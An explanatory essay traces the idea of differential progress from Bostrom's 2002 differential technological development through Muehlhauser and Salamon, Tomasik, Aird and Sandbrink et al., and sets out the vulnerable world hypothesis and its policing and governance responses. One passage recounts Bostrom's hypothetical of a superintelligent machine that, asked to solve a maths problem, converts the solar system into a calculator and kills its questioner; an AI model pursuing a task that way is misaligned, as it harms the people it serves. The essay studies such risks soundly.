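# Differential progress: reducing catastrophic risk through institutions, social norms and economic change

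## What is differential progress, and where did the idea come from?

Differential progress means trying to speed up developments that reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and slow down those that increase it, so that the protective ones come first. These developments can be of any kind, including drugs, mathematical results, treaties and shifts in what citizens will tolerate from their governments. The idea developed among philosophers and researchers who study threats to humanity's survival. It has circulated mostly among them and in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

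Vaccines are the easiest example. Genetic engineering helps doctors cure disease, but it also makes it easier to build a pathogen worse than any in nature. If broad vaccines, quick diagnostics and good protective gear are ready before anybody can assemble such a pathogen in a small laboratory, an accident or attack does limited harm. The same technologies developed in the opposite order would leave many people without a vaccine in time. Having vaccines first doesn't guarantee protection, though. *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that started most of this discussion, describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

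The same logic applies to progress in institutions. Suppose two rival states are each ten years from building a weapon that favors whoever strikes first. If they already have a working system for settling disputes, with inspectors both sides trust and a habit of obeying rulings, they can negotiate limits before either has the weapon. If the weapon comes first, they have to build that system while each fears the other's next move. Foreseeing the danger does not guarantee that the system will come first. As Bostrom points out, people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

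### The risks, and the word "progress"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom reached this idea by sorting risks by how many people a disaster affects (one person, a locality or the whole world) and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks are risks of global disasters from which humanity can't recover. A conventional world war, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover, though the nuclear war might destroy the cities it hit. Catastrophic risk is a looser, wider term that also covers worldwide disasters from which humanity could recover. Writers on differential progress usually have both in mind.

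Nobody can measure total existential risk. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) reported that people who had examined the question typically put it at 10 to 20 per cent over this century, but he warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement. No existential catastrophe has ever occurred, so there is no track record to check these figures against.

Because the second half of the definition covers lost potential, it would also be an existential catastrophe if humanity survived for a million years but never got beyond a primitive level of technology. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore has a reason not to permanently stop developing technology, however dangerous it looks.

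"Progress" usually means improvement, but in "differential progress" it means any relatively lasting change in the world, good or bad. The spread of nationalism could count as progress in this sense, just as the spread of vaccines does. People in the field know the usage is awkward. *Speeding up development*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, cautions that talk of "speeding up progress" wrongly implies that the developments in question are good. The definition at the head of this section uses "development" to avoid that implication.

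### Bostrom's argument about sequence

Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the phrase "differential technological development" in a short passage near the end. He first argues that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and promises large profits, since the world has many independent powers and limited means of monitoring them. Bans are easier to enforce when the technology needs rare materials or large factories. Imperfect regulation may also be enough for some dangers, such as ozone-destroying chemicals. But he worried most about molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines the size of bacteria that copy themselves and could consume the living world. A single violation of a ban might be enough to cause this.

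Even if people cannot reliably prevent a technology, they may be able to influence how fast it arrives and what arrives before it. So Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. For nanotechnology, this meant having defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers could build such weapons, since nobody can learn from a first mistake that is an existential catastrophe. He expected the weapons to come first by default, because a destructive machine looked considerably easier to design than a worldwide defence against it.

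A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose a weapon becomes available in 2040 and the defence against it in 2060, and in each year between them there is a 1 per cent chance that someone uses the weapon and kills everyone. Over the twenty years, the chance of disaster is about 18 per cent. Bringing the defence forward by fifteen years, or delaying the weapon by fifteen years, reduces it to about 5 per cent. Delaying both by a decade leaves the risk unchanged because the gap is still twenty years. Running all research at half speed raises the risk to about 33 per cent because the gap grows to forty years.

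That last result explains why people often present the proposal as an alternative to slowing all technology, as the EA Forum's *Differential progress* does. In 2002 Bostrom argued mostly against relying on bans. In his 2013 FAQ he considered a general slowdown and rejected it. He argued that some technologies protect against others, or against natural threats. A campaign to halt everything would probably fail, and the conflict it caused, or a halt by only some countries, could easily raise the risk. He also thought that cheaper ways of reducing risk were available, though he still favoured stopping or delaying particular technologies, such as biological weapons.

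The order of arrival can also help to rank two technologies that are both dangerous. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, to come before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that a superintelligence could speed up work on nanotechnological defences and so shorten the period of vulnerability, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this passage remarkable in hindsight, since he suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He also points out that the reasoning has a gap, because the period of vulnerability would get worse if a superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders. Applying the principle therefore requires working out which technologies are protective.

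Nielsen also objects that Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. Door locks do not stop a determined burglar, but people are still better off with them. Opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or long delayed some commercially promising nuclear technologies, mainly by making them expensive to develop rather than by prohibiting them. The objection is a good one, but it weakens only the first step of Bostrom's argument, since even an imperfect ban can provide the time that a policy of sequencing needs. Nielsen wants bans included as one tool within differential technological development. He adds that the concept is older than the term, which dates from 2002, and he sees considerable overlap with earlier thinking in safety engineering and sustainability.

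Nearly all of Bostrom's passage concerns technology. In its last two sentences, he says that some developments outside technology are beneficial in almost all scenarios, and names peace, international cooperation and "traditions that help democracies prosper". So the broad idea was there from the start, but he didn't develop it. A footnote suggests why: a million dollars could transform research on existential risk, while the same million spent on world peace would be "like a drop in the ocean". In 2002, when hardly anyone studied existential risk, this was a strong argument for spending the next dollar on research, but it has no bearing on whether peace lowers the risk.

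### From technologies to ideas, and from ideas to institutions

Ten years later, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took up a problem that Bostrom's formula did not cover. They were writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* considered whether AI might improve very rapidly to superhuman levels. Bostrom had already described how this could go wrong. In his example, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. No protective technology would obviously prevent that. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought a good outcome depended partly on answering questions in decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose) and value theory (the study of what is worth wanting)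 before such a machine existed.

They therefore recommended "differential intellectual progress", which the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, quotes as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Differential technological development became a special case of this. The wiki also gives an argument for why progress would happen in the wrong order without intervention. A safe superhuman AI requires work on both capability and safety, while an unsafe one requires only work on capability. Faster computers, better algorithms and larger datasets therefore bring unsafe AI closer by themselves, but they bring safe AI closer only if safety work keeps up.

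Muehlhauser and Salamon had extended the idea from tools to specialist knowledge. Brian Tomasik extended it to society as a whole in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He started from the problem of arms races, in which developers who fear losing build whatever will win, even if it is worse than what they would have wanted, and have no time to consider what anyone else wants. Solving the technical problems does not remove that pressure, so Tomasik proposed advancing things that might: social science, philosophical reflection, a cosmopolitan concern for the interests of foreigners and strangers, and political institutions that make cooperation easier. He called the project "positive-sum" because he hoped that people with very different values would all gain from a slower and more thoughtful world.

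To illustrate the point, Tomasik imagined people in the Middle Ages advancing rapidly to the verge of building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would still have lacked the centuries of political and moral learning between their time and ours, and would have made worse decisions with the technology than we would. He cautiously concluded that faster technological progress as a whole may do more harm than good. Bostrom's formula doesn't address that possibility because it only compares one technology with another.

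In the invented example above, slowing all technology lengthened the dangerous gap, which seems to contradict Tomasik's view that a slowdown might help. A simple model in *Differential progress and information hazards*, Owen Cotton-Barratt's undated lecture notes for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows where the two positions differ. Cotton-Barratt first treats progress as a single quantity, with the risk per year depending only on the level reached and tailing off at high levels. If L is the level, r(L) is the risk per year at that level and v is the speed of advance, then the total exposure to risk between one level and a higher one is the integral of r(L)/v over L. Doubling v halves this exposure, so the best policy in this version of the model is to advance faster.

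He then lets progress have more than one dimension, say technology T and coordination C. Risk per year is now r(T, C), and total risk depends on the path progress takes as well as its speed. If risk rises with T and falls with C, a world that builds up coordination before powerful technology faces less risk along the way than one that does the reverse. With his medieval example, Tomasik is in effect claiming that coordination takes calendar time to develop, so slower technology means more wisdom at each level of technological power. Bostrom's objection to a general slowdown is strongest where the protection is a technology that would be slowed too. Cotton-Barratt thinks that changing direction is plausibly both more effective and easier than changing speed, and he names better coordination and greater wisdom among the directions that look good on almost any assumptions. He also lists the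 relative effect of direction and speed as an open question, reasonably, since nobody has measured r.

Tomasik hedged his proposals heavily. He guessed that direct work on AI did more good per dollar than general philosophical uplift. His practical advice was modest; he might nudge a cousin towards physics and philosophy rather than electrical engineering. He also warned that if thoughtful people slowed down while the most reckless developers carried on at full speed, the outcome could be worse than if nobody had slowed down.

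Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk differs from the other work in this history because he would replace the word "risk" in Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition with "suffering". Bostrom suggests that a stocked underground refuge, from which a few survivors could restart civilisation, would reduce existential risk. Tomasik says that people with his priorities would probably oppose such shelters, because survivors might go on to colonise space and spread suffering there. Two people who both prefer "risk-reducing" developments can therefore work against each other if they want to prevent different disasters.

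### One name for the whole category

By the later 2010s, writers were using the terms for differential progress inconsistently. Tomasik had counted tolerance and political institutions as "intellectual" progress. *Differential Progress*, an online glossary from EA Concepts, did much the same, and described differential intellectual progress as improving humanity's values and means of cooperation before pursuing rapid technological change. Other writers used just "differential progress", without explaining whether they meant something different.

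Michael Aird tried to clarify these terms in a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk. He took Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, removed the word "intellectual" and replaced "progress" with "developments", which gave "prioritizing risk-reducing developments over risk-increasing developments". He proposed calling this whole category "differential progress", with the intellectual and technological versions as subsets. The broader term covers political change, which the older terms described badly or left out. A country's people may know all about democracy, for example, and still lack the political change needed to have it. Aird thought Tomasik's essay had really been about this broader category.

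Some of Aird's readers objected to the name. One argued that slowing down something harmful can hardly count as progress. Aird agreed that "differential development" would have been clearer, but "differential intellectual progress" was already somewhat established, and he thought replacing it in what was mainly a summary would confuse people more than it helped.

Aird also distinguished between whether an action counts as differential progress, which depends on its effect on risk, and whether it is good overall. Later discussions sometimes confuse the two. Handing out bednets to protect children from malaria may be well worth doing for the children's sake, whatever its effect on humanity's long-run prospects. Delaying a technology that is very slightly risky but would make millions of people much better off would count as differential progress, yet might still be a mistake. Where there is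 a choice, Aird tentatively preferred advancing protective developments to obstructing dangerous ones, since people generally like new technology and open knowledge and will fight attempts to restrict them.

Aird's post for Convergence Analysis lists possible examples of risk-reducing change outside technology and ideas: the spread of democracy, cosmopolitanism, pacifism, emotional stability, happiness and economic growth. His possible examples of risk-increasing change are nationalism, egoism and economic growth. He put growth on both lists because its effects were especially disputed, and he said he did not know whether any of the protective examples reduced risk.

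## How does the broad category differ from its intellectual and technological parts?

Aird drew the three ideas as nested circles, with differential technological development inside differential intellectual progress, and both inside differential progress. Funding a better vaccine belongs to all three. Solving a problem in decision theory that makes future AI safer counts as intellectual progress but not technological development. Getting two hostile governments to trust each other a little more may reduce risk without being intellectual or technological progress.

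The distinction between these categories depends on a fairly narrow meaning of "technology". In his post for Convergence Analysis, Aird contrasts a narrow definition (using science in industry and engineering to invent useful things) with a broad one (any means to a human purpose). He reads Bostrom's 2002 proposal as using the narrow definition, which excludes philosophical insights and changes in political institutions.

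Aird, however, uses "intellectual" broadly, to cover both discoveries that are new to humanity and the spread of existing knowledge. Teaching a million schoolchildren how vaccines work would count, because the average person would understand more even though nobody had discovered anything. Aird considered restricting the word to new discoveries but decided against it, partly because Tomasik had already used it for education in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

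That leaves changes in feeling, behaviour and power for the outer part of the largest circle. Aird's unproven examples, from the spread of democracy to economic growth, belong there. Ideas can help with any of these changes. Somebody had to think of democracy, and better psychotherapy might make more people emotionally stable. But the changes can also spread without any further ideas.

### Did anyone have to learn something?

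One of Aird's readers doubted that any differential progress falls outside the intellectual category. The reader first considered distinguishing between creating ideas and implementing them, but that distinction, much like the one between pure and applied research, blurs quickly. The reader then tried calling progress "intellectual" whenever somebody's relevant knowledge increases, but could not think of any change during which nobody learned anything relevant. On that definition, all differential progress is intellectual.

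Another possible definition is that intellectual progress is whatever it would take to get perfectly rational agents to make a change, and the rest is the extra work needed because people are not perfectly rational. This separates the categories, but it means that most of behavioural economics, which studies how people actually decide, does not count as intellectual progress.

Aird replied that the outcome has to depend on what someone learns along the way. His test is to trace the causes that connect an action to the risk-reducing change it is supposed to produce, find any point at which someone comes to know or understand something new, and ask whether the change would still have happened without that learning. The action is differential intellectual progress if the change would not have happened; otherwise, the learning was a by-product. Likewise, an action is differential technological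 development only if the result depended on a change in technology. Aird took this way of talking about causal paths from *The Book of Why*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Suppose democracy does reduce risk. A teacher explains to a student how elections and courts restrain a ruler, and the student starts campaigning for them. The teaching is intellectual progress, because the student wouldn't have campaigned without understanding this. If a listener instead joins the campaign out of enthusiasm, because a charismatic speaker made democracy look glamorous, that is differential progress of a non-intellectual kind. The listener has learned a few things, such as that an admired person likes democracy, but the enthusiasm would have been enough without them.

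In a variation Aird adds, the listener joins after working out that supporting democracy will win the approval of friends. This change counts as intellectual again because it depends on something the listener has come to believe. Whether a change counts as intellectual therefore doesn't show how good anyone's reasons were.

The test resolves the difficulty in principle, as the reader said, but it is harder to apply when a change has several causes. Suppose a citizen hears both the explanation and the stirring speech, and either alone would have produced the change. The test classes the change as non-intellectual because it would have happened without the explanation, even though the explanation was sufficient.

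### Laws and treaties

Laws that copy a known design show another difficulty. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom writes that American institutions handling dangerous pathogens must assess the staff who will have access to them, and that federal agencies vet those people too. He worries that a malicious scientist could look for a country with laxer rules. Such a country could copy the American rule word for word.

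Two countries could pass identical laws, yet the work behind them could fall into different categories under Aird's test. If legislators in one country had never heard of the danger, and a briefing from biologists changed their votes, the law depended on learning. In the other country, legislators might have understood the danger for years, and the law might have passed because an election removed the party that was blocking it. That law depended on a change in who held power.

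Laboratory managers can't obey a rule they have never heard of, so a strict reading of the test makes nearly every law depend on somebody learning something, and the reader's objection returns. A sensible fix is to ask what had been holding the change back. Telling managers about a new rule is routine, whereas finding a majority to pass it may have taken ten years.

Aird accepts that a country adopting democracy has to work out some new things, such as how to divide itself into constituencies and whether to have a president or a parliamentary system. He treats these as borderline cases that could count as either intellectual or non-intellectual progress. He sees progress as clearly non-intellectual when campaigners already know which system they want, whom to approach and what to say, but still have to carry out the campaign.

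A treaty may also depend on an invention. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, counts trustworthy methods of checking compliance as safety technology. Suppose two states would both give up a weapon if each could detect cheating by the other, but no instrument can do this. Engineers build one, diplomats negotiate a treaty that relies on it, and both states stop work on the weapon. The engineers' work is differential technological development, since the outcome depended on their device. The diplomats already had the device and added an agreement. It makes more sense to classify each piece of work separately than to assign the whole treaty to one category.

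Other treaties don't need such a device. In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the weapon "abhorrent", and revulsion probably contributed more to the agreement than any invention did.

### When "technology" includes institutions

Bostrom later used "technology" so broadly that Aird's circles almost coincide. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he counts methods, techniques and "institution design principles" as technology, along with gadgets. In his 2019 paper, he adds scientific ideas, ideologies, concepts and memes. He was asking there whether humanity might one day discover something that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it, and he saw no reason to assume it would be a machine.

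The EA Forum wiki points out that if "technology" has this meaning, differential technological development is "roughly equivalent" to differential progress.

"Roughly" is right because a design for an institution is different from a working institution. It is much easier to copy the statutes of an international court than to create a court whose rulings powerful states obey. A definition limited to designs, ideas and procedures seems to leave out that obedience.

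But Bostrom does not keep to this limit. In the 2019 paper, his examples of differential technological development include strengthening the treaty against biological weapons and maintaining the worldwide taboo on them. *Nick Bostrom*, a draft introduction to his work, quotes a passage in which he counts institutions as technology. Yet when he compares ways of protecting civilisation from its own discoveries, he lists restricting technological development separately from changing people's motives, improving policing and building global governance. That comparison is easier to follow if "technology" has a narrower meaning.

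Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) kept the word "technology" in *Differential technology development* for a different reason. They had considered the names "differential progress" and "responsible innovation sequencing". When they announced the paper, they explained that the technological term fitted best with the literature on responsible innovation, a field concerned with steering research towards socially desirable ends. They wanted researchers and policymakers outside a small community to take up the idea. They also saw merit in defining technology as widely as Bostrom does, or in extending the concept beyond technology, so their choice of name doesn't imply that institutions matter less.

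The narrow word also suits the paper's subject, which is how one technology can reduce the risks of another. Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors, gives examples in his chapter. Seat belts are a defensive technology because they protect people without changing how a car works. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the power plant that causes the harm, while solar power is a substitute because it can replace the plant.

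*Differential technology development* originally had a subtitle that called the approach a "responsible innovation principle". In a December 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues instead called it a "consideration" and described it as one lens to use within a broader system for governing innovation. On this view, people mostly use laws and agencies to carry out differential technology development. Aird's view is that laws and agencies can also be among the developments people try to bring forward.

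### Reducing risk and doing good

Aird drew "good actions" as another circle that overlaps heavily, but not completely, with differential progress. In his examples, bednets may be good without counting as differential progress, while delaying a very slightly risky technology may be differential progress but not a good action.

The harm and benefit of such a delay can be very unequal. Suppose a new drug would save a million lives a year, and delaying it by ten years would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. The delay counts as differential progress, and ten million people die because of it. If only the 8 billion people now alive matter, the lower extinction risk saves 0.008 of a life on average. If future generations matter equally, that number is larger, but humanity's future would have to contain ten billion billion lives for the delay to save as many as it loses.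 Some philosophers who work on existential risk take futures of that size seriously, so they and Aird could agree that the delay is differential progress but disagree about whether it is a mistake.

Bostrom wants existential risk to be the dominant concern when people act for humanity as a whole. In 2002 he proposed a rule called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. But even he offered it as a rule of thumb, because there are other moral objectives besides preventing such a disaster.

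### Advancing protection or slowing danger

Aird tentatively preferred advancing protective developments to slowing dangerous ones, partly because restrictions provoke resistance. He gave two more reasons in a footnote. The first was that attempts to ban research or restrict knowledge have a patchy record, so people should demand stronger evidence before trying them. The second was that most kinds of progress bring benefits unrelated to catastrophe, which advancing a protective technology tends to add and blocking a dangerous one tends to remove. He thought these claims needed more evidence than he could give in the post.

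Sandberg reviewed a range of attempts to control technology and found that none of the bans he examined was completely effective. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions, such as when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have held because there was little demand for it. American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to send across borders. After Congress stopped federal funding in 1996 for research that harms human embryos, private donors and individual states paid for stem cell work instead.

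He also argues from the number of independent actors. Suppose twenty well-meaning laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Having many actors helps with protective work. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of recognising a good vaccine project, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

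This is a good argument for funding vaccines, but it doesn't apply to much of what Aird added to the category. The case for advancing helpful developments rather than slowing harmful ones is weaker for institutions than for technologies. A treaty may need every major power to join. If ten states each have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of one another, the chance that all ten agree is 11 per cent. Campaigners for democracy also can't count on the welcome that people give to new technology, because the rulers they would replace have strong reasons to fight them.

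Slowing developments outside technology has its own difficulties. Aird suggests that people might slow the spread of a harmful ideology by making it less visible, or be less productive themselves to slow economic growth if it turned out to be dangerous. Governments that tried to make an ideology less visible would face objections about free speech, and one person working less would hardly affect the world economy.

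Some ways of slowing a danger restrict nobody, though. Bostrom advises scientists not to work on laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium in smaller plants with less energy. A physicist who chooses another subject provokes no resistance. Bostrom also answers the objection that somebody else will do the work anyway. If a scientist's efforts don't affect when a discovery arrives, he argues, they waste money and should stop for that reason. If they do, stopping delays the discovery, and even a month could matter when the danger continues until a defence is ready. He also warns that developing defences sooner cannot solve the problem where attack keeps a lasting advantage, so protective technology is not enough on its own in those cases, whatever its political appeal.

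### What the classification changes

It matters little which category a borderline case goes in, as Aird himself thought. The broad category is more useful earlier, when someone is deciding where to look for a remedy. Nielsen observes that differential technological development assumes the cure for technology is more technology, and that this assumption moves power towards people with technical expertise. Someone working with the broad category can also consider a law, a stronger taboo or a decision to do without the technology.

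Aird's test helps match the remedy to what is missing. If nobody knows how to detect a hidden weapons programme, engineers and scientists need to find a way. If officials could detect it but don't understand why they should, someone needs to explain it to them. If they understand but won't act, further research is unlikely to change their minds, which leaves campaigning, bargaining or winning elections.

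The locks on American nuclear weapons show what can go wrong when people supply only the technology. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, which are meant to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the military resented them, that installation lagged for many years despite an order to install them, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros.

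## By what routes could institutions, norms and values change the level of risk?

An invention that one society could survive might destroy another. Bostrom bases *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on this point and compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

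Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

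Whether a discovery like that would be fatal depends on how people govern themselves and what they want. Bostrom thinks it would be fatal in the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for a world with three features, all of which he thinks our world has. First, governments have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop a person or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly objects to the act. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, so states can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

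The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of this condition. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that percentage of the population. People might recover from such a disaster, so it would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

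### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who would do the damage and why.

| Bostrom's example | How the damage happens | Social changes that could help |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | Preventive policing in every country |
| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | A few powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | Global governance, or friendlier relations between those states |
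| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | A great many people each gain from an act that does slight harm, and the harm adds up | Regulation that enough states adopt and enforce |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | Responsible people go ahead with a technology whose hidden danger they have missed | More caution and checking beforehand |

A technology can count as "easy nukes" by being very easy to use or very destructive. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom expects that some group would destroy civilisation within a few years if the same effort could produce a germ that killed billions from a single release. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

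Strangelets are particles of a hypothetical form of matter, and in Bostrom's example a physics experiment starts a process that converts the whole planet into that matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but their calculations are sometimes wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

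Institutions matter even when the danger depends on a question of physics. Suppose the Manhattan Project's 1945 calculation had left a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ruling this out would have taken ten more years. Bostrom thinks the project's leaders would have wanted to wait but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A reliable agreement between the rivals to hold off would then have been as useful as better physics.

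### Four responses

Bostrom describes four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One of them, restricting technological development, aims to change technology, but people would still have to do it through laws, funding decisions and professional restraint. The other three (changing motives, preventive policing and global governance) change society, although the police might rely heavily on cameras and software.

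As in his earlier work, Bostrom expects restriction to be useful only for particular technologies. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gives up on restriction too early. He argues that comparing discovery to drawing balls from an urn makes it look random, when technologies grow out of one another in ways that researchers can study. With a good enough map of these connections, people could identify the dangerous technologies, the black balls, in advance and not develop them. Ćirković compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who knows which parts tend to fail, instead of monitoring every part all the time. But nobody has such a map, and attackers could also use one to find the dangerous technologies.

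### Changing what people want

Bostrom's calculations suggest that making people kinder would do surprisingly little to prevent the misuse of dangerous technology, whether by lone individuals bent on destruction or by large numbers of people who are tempted to misuse it.

Nobody knows how many people would have to use a new weapon to devastate civilisation. One person might be enough if the weapon were a germ, but it might take hundreds if it were a bomb that could destroy only one city. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. On this assumption, he estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction (the "apocalyptic residual") would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

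The figures assume that the probability distribution of N, the number of users needed to cause devastation, is spread evenly over k orders of magnitude, from 1 to 10ᵏ. If n people are willing to cause devastation, it follows when N is no larger than n, which has a probability of log₁₀(n)/k. Halving n lowers that probability by log₁₀(2)/k, or roughly 0.3/k. The reduction is about 10 percentage points if k is 3 and about 5 if k is 6.

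For example, suppose there are 1,000 willing destroyers and k is 3, so that disaster is certain. Stopping 500 of them helps only if the weapon needs more than 500 users, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. Halving the risk would require reducing the number of willing destroyers to about 32.

The formula gives percentage points, which match Bostrom's percentages only when disaster is nearly certain to begin with, as his definition of this vulnerability assumes it is. If there were only ten willing destroyers, the risk would start at 33 per cent and halving their number would cut it to 23 per cent, a reduction of almost a third. Changing motives is therefore more useful when few dangerous people have access. Bostrom makes a similar point about the first years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those specialists could noticeably reduce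 the risk until other protections were ready.

Bostrom's other calculation concerns ordinary people who would do a little harm for a small gain. In it, an action saves anyone who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. Most people would refrain if the saving were tiny, but he guesses that less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half of humanity, given how little most people donate to global charities.

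Suppose people will give up at most 1 per cent of their income to avoid contributing to a disaster, and a huge moral improvement doubles that limit to 2 per cent. For someone earning $30,000 a year, the limit rises from $300 to $600. The improvement prevents a disaster only if the harmful action would save that person between $300 and $600, and other people in proportion. If the saving is smaller, the world was already safe, and if it is larger, the disaster still happens. Bostrom concedes that people may give up much more to avoid contributing to a harm than they would to do good, so the starting limit may be higher than charitable giving implies. But doubling a higher limit would still help only if the saving fell between the old limit and the new one.

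Both calculations leave out indirect effects, as Bostrom acknowledges in a note. If many people became slightly more benevolent, they might support stronger institutions they had previously opposed, and those institutions could restrain the people who hadn't changed. Kinder values could therefore have a small direct effect but a large effect through politics, which Bostrom doesn't estimate.

### A few powerful states

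Changing attitudes looks much more promising when only a few actors can do the damage. The apocalyptic residual may contain thousands of unknown people, and failing to persuade one of them could be enough for a disaster. A "safe first strike" scenario may involve only two governments, and Bostrom observes that it would be far less alarming if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Changes in attitude could prevent a war that neither side wants. Suppose a leader thinks that being struck first would do the country 100 units of harm, and that striking first would do 20, through fallout, lost trade and remorse. Waiting has an expected harm of 100 times the chance that the rival attacks, so striking first looks better once that chance exceeds 20 per cent. If the leader comes to care more about the rival's citizens and puts the harm from striking first at 60, the threshold rises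 to 60 per cent. The rival government sees this and has less to fear, so it has less reason to attack, and waiting becomes safer for both.

But the rival has to believe the change is real, and a new leader could reverse it. Bostrom calls this kind of change difficult, but easier than converting almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

### Policing and world government

Better motives offer only partial protection, so Bostrom turns to policing and global governance. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each could destroy a city, the police would have to catch almost all of them before they acted.

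To show what this might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones record continuously, and software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways people could use such a system.

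More surveillance could lower the risk from lone attackers but raise the risk from states. Monitoring citizens doesn't remove a government's own reasons to attack another country. It might also make war worse, because, as Bostrom notes, the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

For the danger from states, Bostrom wants an authority that could order all of them to give up a weapon and inspect them as closely as necessary. In theory, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, so the authority would not have to be a democratic world government. Some dangers would require both global authority and domestic surveillance. If a single release of a germ could kill billions of people, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their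 privacy, would put the whole world at risk.

Bostrom suggests that governments might need to build the system before a specific threat appears and leave it mostly unused until then, though many people would rather wait for the threat before accepting any of this. His reasoning resembles his argument about the order in which technologies arrive. Negotiations can take decades, and both superpowers feared nuclear war throughout the Cold War but kept their nuclear weapons. A new threat might leave much less time. A biology laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to commit mass murder.

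### The danger of lasting tyranny

The main objection, which Bostrom raises himself, is that a government with these powers could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Despots could use surveillance to stop a rebellion before it began, and an intolerant majority could use it to enforce its views. A world government would also remove the rival countries in which people might try something better, so political progress might end permanently if that government adopted a destructive ideology. Even an unused system would carry some of this danger, because whoever came to power later could switch it on.

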